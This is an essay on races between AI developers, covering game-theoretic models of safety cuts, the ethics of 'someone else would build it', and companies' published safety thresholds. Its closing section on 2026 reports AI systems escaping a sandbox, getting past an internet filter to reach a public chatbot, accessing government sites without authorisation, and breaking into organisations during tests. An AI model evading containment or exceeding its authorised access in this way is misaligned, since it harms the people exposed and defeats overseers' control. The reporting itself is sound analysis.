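*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the pressure to cut safety is much stronger. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can win by taking risks when μ is low.

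In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs the same.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same s. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

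s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both make the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
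| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they believe they are weak, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. At e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

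These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, a team that is slightly behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. A commenter on the incentive-gradients post points out that real races rarely have such a sharp threshold, because nobody is sure who will win and the runner-up can still do well. The commenter concludes that it probably isn't a problem for developers to know somewhat more about one another.

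Emery-Xu and colleagues test this by adding luck. In their model of two states, a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain, and it helps more when the race is more decisive. If the two rivals are equal, one that gives up a tenth of full safety might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52% in an indecisive race and to 99% in a very decisive one. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

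Luck also changes the effect of information. In the main case they plot, with high enmity, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is so decisive that that same cut in safety raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 65% or more. In less decisive races full knowledge is safer, because a state that knows it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. They suggest that races become more decisive as the goal gets nearer and the remaining steps become clearer. Tan similarly argues that reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, but near the end might prompt the losing side to launch an unsafe system.

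So developers have more reason to reveal their progress early than late. But neither model includes outside experts who could use the information to find flaws, which was the main argument given earlier for disclosure. A company near the end of a race could show its results to independent reviewers without keeping its rivals informed of its progress.

A rival's hostility matters as well as how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use risky technologies. In the model, a state that is behind holds back unless it catches up, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or the one behind isn't very capable. A developer with such a rival can set q low and stay close to its absolute threshold. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise research which found that a wide gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. A leader should therefore be much less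 reassured by a wide lead if its rival is very hostile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Both sides then invest less in safety, because each side's own investment only partly protects it. With two teams, e = 1, μ = 1, no information and no luck, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75% if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's. Builders who doubt that the first AGI can prevent later disasters may therefore make the first AGI itself more dangerous.

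### When the size of the catastrophe deters nobody

One might expect developers to slow down if they believed that a failed launch would kill everyone. Tan argues that in a race they wouldn't. Two players each decide whether to launch. A launch succeeds with probability π and gives the leader a prize worth V, at a cost of I. If it fails, both players lose D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

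- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player launches or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Launching is better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

With π at 0.6, I at 1 and D at 100, a player will launch for any prize worth more than 1.7, but launching has a positive expected value for that player only if the prize exceeds 68. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". At a prize of 50, launching loses 11 on average, but following loses 40. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 668 and the bottom stays at 1.7. A planner who counted both players' losses would require a prize of 135 even with D at 100.

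The cancellation is correct given the assumptions, but they are strong. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival will launch at once with the same risk, so in the relative threshold q is 1 and p equals a. If the rival might also wait, and waiting makes the launch safer, the two risks are no longer equal and D matters again.

Suppose q is 0.8 and v is 0.95. Launching still has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but waiting has only a 33% chance. Even if a player that waits cannot win any of the prize, it should now launch only for a prize above 13 when D is 100, and above 118 when D is 1,000. A one-in-five chance that waiting will be mutual is enough to make a larger catastrophe a stronger reason to wait.

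Tan explains a contrary result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in much the same way. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. According to Tan, their players haven't yet started to race, while his assume that the other is racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races get safer when the players fear disaster more, because their players choose how careful to be while they race. In Tan's basic model, the risk is already fixed when the players decide whether to launch.

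Tan's model is more troubling when each player thinks it is the safer one. The advantage of launching then includes an extra term, which he calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success)

If D is 100, a player that rates itself at 0.7 and its rival at 0.5 gains 20 from this term alone. Launching reduces its payoff by only 1, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless. If D is 1,000, the gain is 200. The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more reason its low opinion of its rival gives it to hurry, so concern about safety offers little protection against overrating oneself.

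### Yudkowsky's bar

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set a low bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that he would "take" a powerful AGI that carried out a "pivotal" feat of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would regard anything safer as a luxury.

The bar follows from his belief that developers using existing techniques weren't on course to build an AGI that avoided killing everyone, so he would put p close to zero. Suppose that p is 0.02 and that somebody else is 90% likely to launch first. Even if waiting would succeed 95% of the time when nobody else launched first, it gives only an 11% chance of a good outcome overall, and launching a system with a 50% chance is far better. If p were 0.5, waiting would give a 55% chance, and launching the same system would be worse than waiting.

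His condition also requires the system to do something "pivotal", meaning something that changes the situation, which an ordinary commercial product wouldn't do. A launch that killed nobody but left everyone else free to build a lethal AGI would only postpone the disaster he expects. His scale also differs from the one used for launch risk, since an AGI that killed 900 million people would still meet his condition.

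Yudkowsky used the 50% figure to show how little he was asking for, not to advise companies to launch at 50%. He thought existing techniques would fail to deliver even that. His threshold depends on the belief that rivals have little chance of success, so a company that gives its rivals a fair chance can't adopt it.

Someone who does share that belief must also apply it to their own system. Suppose that only 2% of AGI designs are safe, and that a theorist's method of checking designs is right 90% of the time. If the theorist's design passes, it has about a 16% chance of being safe, because most designs that pass are dangerous ones the check missed. For that chance to reach 50%, the check would have to pass fewer than one in 50 of the dangerous designs.

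A 16% chance is still better than the 11% from waiting, so if rivals are that close and that dangerous, the rule favours launching a system that will probably kill everyone. But if the theorist could persuade enough rivals to slow down that q fell from 0.9 to 0.8, waiting would give a 21% chance and would be better than launching.

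## Whether "someone else would build it" justifies building

A builder can lower the total risk by going ahead and still wrong the people it endangers. Suppose a rival's launch would carry a 40% risk of killing everyone, and a more careful builder launches first with a system whose risk is 20%. Everyone is safer than they would have been, but the careful builder is exposing them to a 20% risk without having asked them. A burglar who robs a house because a greedier burglar was on the way also leaves the owners better off, but he still owes them what he took. In the 1970s two British philosophers disagreed about this kind of excuse, using the example of a chemist offered work on weapons.

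### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), describes George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes such research. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that it will continue even if George refuses. The post would then go to a contemporary with no scruples, who would probably pursue the work more zealously.

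Utilitarianism judges an act by how much well-being results, so utilitarians think George should obviously take the job. Williams says many people would wonder whether this answer could possibly be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that he objects to how utilitarians reach the answer, and isn't offering George as a simple counterexample. They hold George as responsible for what he lets his colleague do as for what he does himself, a doctrine known as negative responsibility. This excludes the idea that each person is specially responsible for their own actions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means wholeness more than honesty. George has built his life around certain convictions, and utilitarianism would require him to drop them whenever other people's plans change which act produces the most well-being.

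Williams's argument implies that a builder must consider more than a rival's recklessness and is responsible for its own launch. The argument doesn't rule out building AGI.

### When an act makes no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) starts with a similar scientist, who wishes his country didn't develop chemical weapons but says that if he doesn't develop them, somebody else will. Glover notes that somebody will always take a job as a hired killer too, so the argument seems to excuse almost anything. He still concludes that people should accept it when an act makes no difference, but much of his paper is about how often acts do make a difference.

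One mistake is to think a contribution is trivial because the whole problem is enormous. Another is to ignore harm spread too thinly to notice. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Under Glover's *principle of divisibility*, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

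The excuse can also fail because of side effects. A scientist who refuses the job may find something more useful to do. Refusing also makes the field slightly less respectable among his colleagues, while accepting would make it more so. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others have. Glover calls these spirals. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

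If the balance still favours taking the job after all this, Glover thinks the scientist should take it, because refusing just to keep one's own hands clean usually harms somebody else. He also denies that overruling a moral feeling destroys a person's integrity. Someone horrified by experiments on animals, for example, may think about the medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, adds another utilitarian reply, that George should ask whether his commitments are worth having.

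Williams distrusts appeals to side effects. If taking the job really is best, George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and can't count for much. His example also wouldn't influence many people, because his situation isn't public enough. This second point doesn't apply to the founder of an AGI company, because investors, recruits and rivals all react to the announcement. Their reactions may be the largest consequence of founding the company.

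### Replacing a worse builder or adding another

George's laboratory has one post, and somebody will fill it. Few decisions about AGI are so tidy. The rival with a 40% launch risk and the newcomer with 20% could affect each other in several ways:

| What the newcomer does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Stays out | 40% |
| Replaces the rival | 20% |
| Competes, with an even chance of launching first, and the first launch ends the danger | 30% |
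| Competes on the same terms, but the rush adds ten points to each side's risk | 40% |
| Competes, and both launch because neither can stop the other | 52% |

Publishing a method that others will soon find doesn't replace a worse publisher, since the same paper does the same harm whoever writes it. Imminent discovery makes publication less harmful, but it is no reason to publish, and the remaining harm can still be large. In the earlier publishing example, launching one month sooner still causes about 670,000 expected deaths if the design has a 5% chance of working and somebody takes it up. George's argument would apply only if the next discoverer would publish something more dangerous, such as a full recipe instead of an outline.

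Joining a company that is already building AGI is closest to George's case. A large company with many applicants will fill the job anyway, so the newcomer's effect depends on how they differ from the next candidate. But companies try to hire whoever will advance the work most, so a person offered a job making models more capable is, in the company's opinion, the keen colleague and not George. Being more careful than the next candidate helps only if the job lets that care influence the work.

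William Saunders had such a job, spending three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI that exceeds human abilities before he resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he recalls that OpenAI's draft safety framework didn't say whether the company would release systems it had rated a critical risk. He and several others argued for a commitment not to release such systems unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made one. When he later proposed ways to improve how the company made decisions, he felt ignored. He also warns that if all the talent goes to the companies, nobody outside will be able to assess what they are doing. So a careful employee can achieve something inside a company, but has to compare that with what they could achieve in government or at an independent institute.

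Founders raise new money, buy more computers and hire people to use them, so unless they can show otherwise, they are adding a competitor rather than taking a place someone else would have filled. They might replace a worse builder by hiring away researchers essential to a reckless company. Saunders wonders whether the United States could have attracted all the scientists capable of building an atomic bomb and then not built one. A founder who copied that plan would have the best researchers work only on safety, though few investors would fund it.

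### Why the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said they were needed

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit. In December 2015 they and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit meant to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

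OpenAI didn't replace Google, whose AI laboratories carried on. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and Google announced a competing chatbot within three months. By then OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm and taken billions of dollars from Microsoft. In OpenAI's defence, Google's researchers had invented the transformer and would probably have built similar systems without a rival, perhaps with less public attention. Nobody can know for certain, but the visible evidence is much more consistent with OpenAI adding a competitor than replacing one.

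Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need access to systems close to human level because the most serious safety problems may appear only in such systems. This reason doesn't depend on whether others would build them. But the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 uses the replacement argument. It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, and calls this a calculated bet.

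Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off the rush, so its restraint delayed the release by less than a year. In March 2024 it released a model that it said outperformed GPT-4 on common tests. Critics objected, having understood that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier forward. But Anthropic was also the first large developer to publish a policy tying safeguards to capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Glover's spirals seem to have run both toward faster development and toward stronger safeguards.

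Saunders criticises both companies. He saw no serious attempt at OpenAI to follow the rules on racing that he recommends. In 2018, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, but he considered the promise mostly unrealistic. Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove a proposed oversight body from SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, arguing that its mandate was too vague. Saunders replies that the company could have tried to improve the body. His criticism is persuasive, because a developer that builds because its rivals are reckless should want somebody to restrain them.

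The premise that AGI is coming anyway is also open to question. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises the stories that make AI's current direction look inevitable. Founders who use the premise to raise money help to make it true. OpenAI, which was created as an alternative to Google, has supplied the founders of at least three more competitors, including Musk, who started xAI in 2023, and Sutskever, who started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

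### Saunders's principles

Saunders says a developer is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that the world will be better off if it wins. By this definition, a company can be racing even if its rivals take no notice. He proposes eight principles, which he thinks are safer to follow than each person's own forecast of the consequences, since that forecast may be biased or misinformed.

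Saunders sets two conditions for decisions that risk disaster. The people deciding should seek the broadest legitimate authority possible, and at least include somebody with no conflict of interest. They also shouldn't impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. A benefit 1.1 times the harm wouldn't be enough for Saunders, though ten times might be. If the benefit is averting the rival's 40% risk, and the harm is the builder's own risk, a tenfold margin would require a launch risk of 4% or less. The careful builder, at 20%, would fail this test even though it halves the danger.

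Saunders would be stricter still in some cases. He says he could accept the first atomic test given overwhelming evidence that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. He isn't sure what probability of doom would have been too high, but thinks 1 in 1,000 likely was. This is his judgement about one bomb test, and he doesn't derive the figure. Under the survival formula used earlier, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would suit a builder with no close rival in a world where the background hazard is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

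Developers in a race should also write down in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close their rivals are, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. Saunders warns against racing a competitor that is close behind only because it copies the leader, since it may be unable to overtake.

Under the last two, people should not give power to anyone nobody can hold accountable, and should notice when they can no longer keep their own principles. He thinks the safest default when that happens is to leave.

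Saunders bases his rule about when to stop on the Manhattan Project. Had he joined to prevent Hitler from getting the bomb, he would have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to build one, as Rotblat did. He doesn't expect an AI company to send everybody home, but it could move its staff from making models more intelligent to making existing ones more reliable. Under his rule, it should do so if its lead is large enough, or if it or its rival has changed so much that its victory would no longer be clearly better than the rival's.

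### Tegmark and the case for taking part

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members say that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. His essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) criticizes Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies gain the lead by scaling up AI quickly, which applies similar reasoning to countries. Tegmark calls the result a suicide race. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides would lose if either built AGI now, because people are closer to building it than to controlling it. He also says a Western sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one. He would build controllable "tool AI" for specific goals, and allow AGI only once its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees.

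If Tegmark is right about control, George and his keen colleague would do the same harm, and a careful developer would achieve little by taking part. The strongest defence of taking part is that care improves the odds of a good outcome. If everyone who takes the danger seriously refuses to build, people who take it less seriously will run the tests, advise governments and decide when to launch. A careful company at the front can study the systems that matter, show that a safeguard is affordable and use its lead to pause. People who fear a permanent dictatorship more than a loss of control also have a reason to care who wins, although an AGI that nobody controlled would serve neither side.

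This defence is sound, but it depends on the company staying careful while it earns and spends enough to remain at the front. Tegmark's case also depends on forecasts. He considers it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI in time, and his claims about how China would respond go beyond the evidence he gives. Even a developer who rejects both forecasts has only justified being in a position to test, warn and pause. It would need a separate argument for each release that makes its rivals hurry.

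### Telling a reason from an excuse

If a developer is building AGI because someone worse would otherwise build it, that reason no longer holds once the worse builder drops out or a better one appears. The developer should be able to name the rival, the evidence that the rival is close, and the finding that would end the project. A developer that treats every change in the race as a reason to continue isn't really building because of the rival.

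The reviewers should include people who lose nothing if the project stops and who can see the evidence about rivals as well as the safety tests. Saunders wouldn't rely on the safety staff alone, because people who have worked hard to make something safe find it hard to think critically about what could still go wrong. Some of the reviewers should be people who would bear the risk without sharing in the profits.

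A developer that justifies building AGI by saying someone else would build it can imagine a rival making the same argument. It can then list what it would demand before believing the rival, such as outside tests, a written stopping rule, and perhaps a right for somebody else to halt the launch, and it should already have offered the rival everything on that list.

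## The thresholds AI developers have adopted

Several AI companies have published rules for when they would hold back a dangerous system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. The companies differ over whether that promise still holds when a rival ignores the danger.

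### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, set an absolute threshold. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. But it warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

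Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4, the July 2026 edition, the company describes its old promise as one to make its own models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It now commits to a delay in two situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

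Anthropic's commitments don't cover the case that worries it most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. The formula for a relative threshold also requires less confidence in this case, but the lowest threshold in the earlier table was still 27%, while Anthropic's commitments set no minimum.

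Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead also ends when the lead does, however high the risk still is. Suppose a finished system has a launch risk of 20% and Anthropic is six months ahead. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, the risk will be 19% when the lead runs out. Even if the work went ten times as fast, the risk would still be about 12%, and Anthropic could launch without breaking this commitment. Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

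Both commitments start late. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't count if it greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress by as much. Anyone who fears that a system could escape before testing is finished would want both commitments to start much earlier.

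Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, reports a second reason. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This shows how much room the old policy left for the incentive to bias Anthropic's judgement,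 though it doesn't mean that it did.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still thought it better to drop the promises openly than to break them quietly. Other critics said that if the pledge had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written it that way from the start.

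The critics are right that a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep gives employees and rivals little to rely on. Anthropic's reasoning is sound if it is safer than the companies that would overtake it, but that is the estimate a developer is most likely to get wrong. The new policy includes a partial check. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its safeguards compare with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must both approve. For other risk reports, the chief executive and one designated staff member decide.

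Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic is required to use them only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. They get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

### Clauses about rivals at other companies

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise, which Saunders thought unrealistic, makes a rival's progress a reason for OpenAI to hold back. This fits the earlier result that a developer gains nothing by racing a rival that is just as safe. But OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious, and a company that considers itself the safest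 may never find one that qualifies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High" in a dangerous ability, and during development too for one rated "Critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

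OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, not when OpenAI expects one to. But the least careful developer would still set the minimum standard for everyone else. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because one more dangerous system adds little risk once several exist. Each company could truthfully conclude that its own system adds little, like Glover's bandits, who each took only one bean from every plate but together emptied the plates.

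OpenAI addresses legal requirements, such as those of the European Union's AI Act, in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A competitor's violation doesn't excuse a company from its own legal duty, so regulation could set an absolute threshold where a voluntary policy doesn't.

In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) warned that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. It published version 3.1 in April 2026. Google DeepMind says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". It also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with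 limited external accountability. Outsiders would therefore struggle to tell how much weight it gave to its rivals' behaviour.

The threshold in Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework also depends on competitors, though it doesn't mention them. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company couldn't reduce the danger. Once a rival has released a system with the same ability, Meta's model no longer meets that condition.

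OpenAI made a new promise on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building systems beyond each new capability threshold. The first test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

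The promise is absolute, but applying it requires a measure. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. It adds that Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce the limits. A dangerous model could also predict text less well than a safe one, so a developer can at most use perplexity to decide when to look for better evidence of safety.

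| Policy | What the company undertakes | Type of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Absolute, with a warning that it might change |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Delay while it has a significant lead, or until it matches careful rivals | Relative |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Relative, and stricter when a careful rival is close |
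| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Apply safeguards at High and Critical, but perhaps adjust them if a rival doesn't | Absolute, with a relative exception |
| OpenAI statement, November 2026 | Never build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control | Absolute, with no agreed measure |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, 2025 | Apply safeguards at critical capability levels, perhaps depending on whether others do | Relative |
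| Meta, 2025 | Stop work on a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Relative, because "uniquely" depends on other systems |

### What "low" risk commits a company to

None of these policies requires a minimum probability that a system is aligned. The better-than-even chance in OpenAI's Charter refers to a rival's chance of finishing AGI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company commits itself to little because it specifies so little about the level of assurance it needs. The post adds that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

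Elon Musk's company xAI came closest to setting a numerical threshold for alignment. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would therefore pass, and the threshold covers only one test, which the model might recognise.

Most companies describe risk in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". One reader might take a rating like "low" to mean 2% and another 0.1%. A 2% launch risk would be acceptable under the 19% threshold for existing people's life-years but not under the 1% threshold for humanity's survival. A 0.1% risk would satisfy both, but would still be ten times the strictest conversion of the British limit for industrial accidents. Unless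 readers know which figure the company means, they can't tell which of these standards it has met.

The difference grows when a company repeats the same rating, even if the rating is accurate each time. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the systems in each quarterly report added a new 0.1% risk of irreversible catastrophe, the total risk over ten years (40 reports) would be about 4%. At 2% a quarter, it would be about 55%.

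After publishing a rating, Anthropic must keep to the safeguards it described or report any departure from them, and an outsider could catch it dropping one. It must also explain whether and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it considers a model a significant danger in absolute terms, it must say so, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. But it doesn't promise to withdraw a model whose rating gets worse, and it has set no limit on risk, so an outsider couldn't catch it exceeding one.

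The companies have a reasonable excuse for not giving figures, since nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well and a precise figure might give false comfort. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a rough range would avoid most of the false precision. Reviewers would learn much more from "between 0.1% and 3%, mainly because the system may recognise our tests" than from "low", and they could challenge the estimate.

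Anthropic can set precise targets. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting past its own models' safeguards that was at least as good as everything outside participants had found for rewards. The company says it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. But Anthropic doesn't treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments, and it could miss one without having to delay a launch.

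### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their strongest models in 2026, usually in response to something that had already gone wrong.

After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped this training for two weeks for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test a system. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, also reported concerns about security and alignment. OpenAI's published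 thresholds concern what a model can do and don't specify a two-week pause, so the company appears to have made a new judgement in response to the incident.

A written threshold played a larger part in OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest rating, for hacking ability, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model, keeping the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The rating affected how OpenAI handled Astra before and after release, as it is meant to under the framework, but it didn't prevent the release, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

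*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI then paused some of its work without waiting for them. On 20 September an agent in training got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. Webtekno reports that this exposed users' images, and that the incidents before the pause also included unauthorised access to government websites. By 25 September OpenAI had paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, as well as ordinary use of those models with tools.

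OpenAI set no end date for the pause and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. At the start of December, Webtekno reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says the pause puts it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI again made a new judgement in deciding to pause, and the decision was much stricter than the clause about rivals would have required, since that clause can only loosen OpenAI's safeguards.

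On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model because of its behaviour rather than its capabilities. No written threshold clearly covers this case. According to the forum post on the Preparedness Framework, hacking ability was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, so a disobedient model with weaker abilities might not have triggered any.

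Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted hacking evaluations run by outsiders and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its commitments about competitors didn't require either step, but it had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best.

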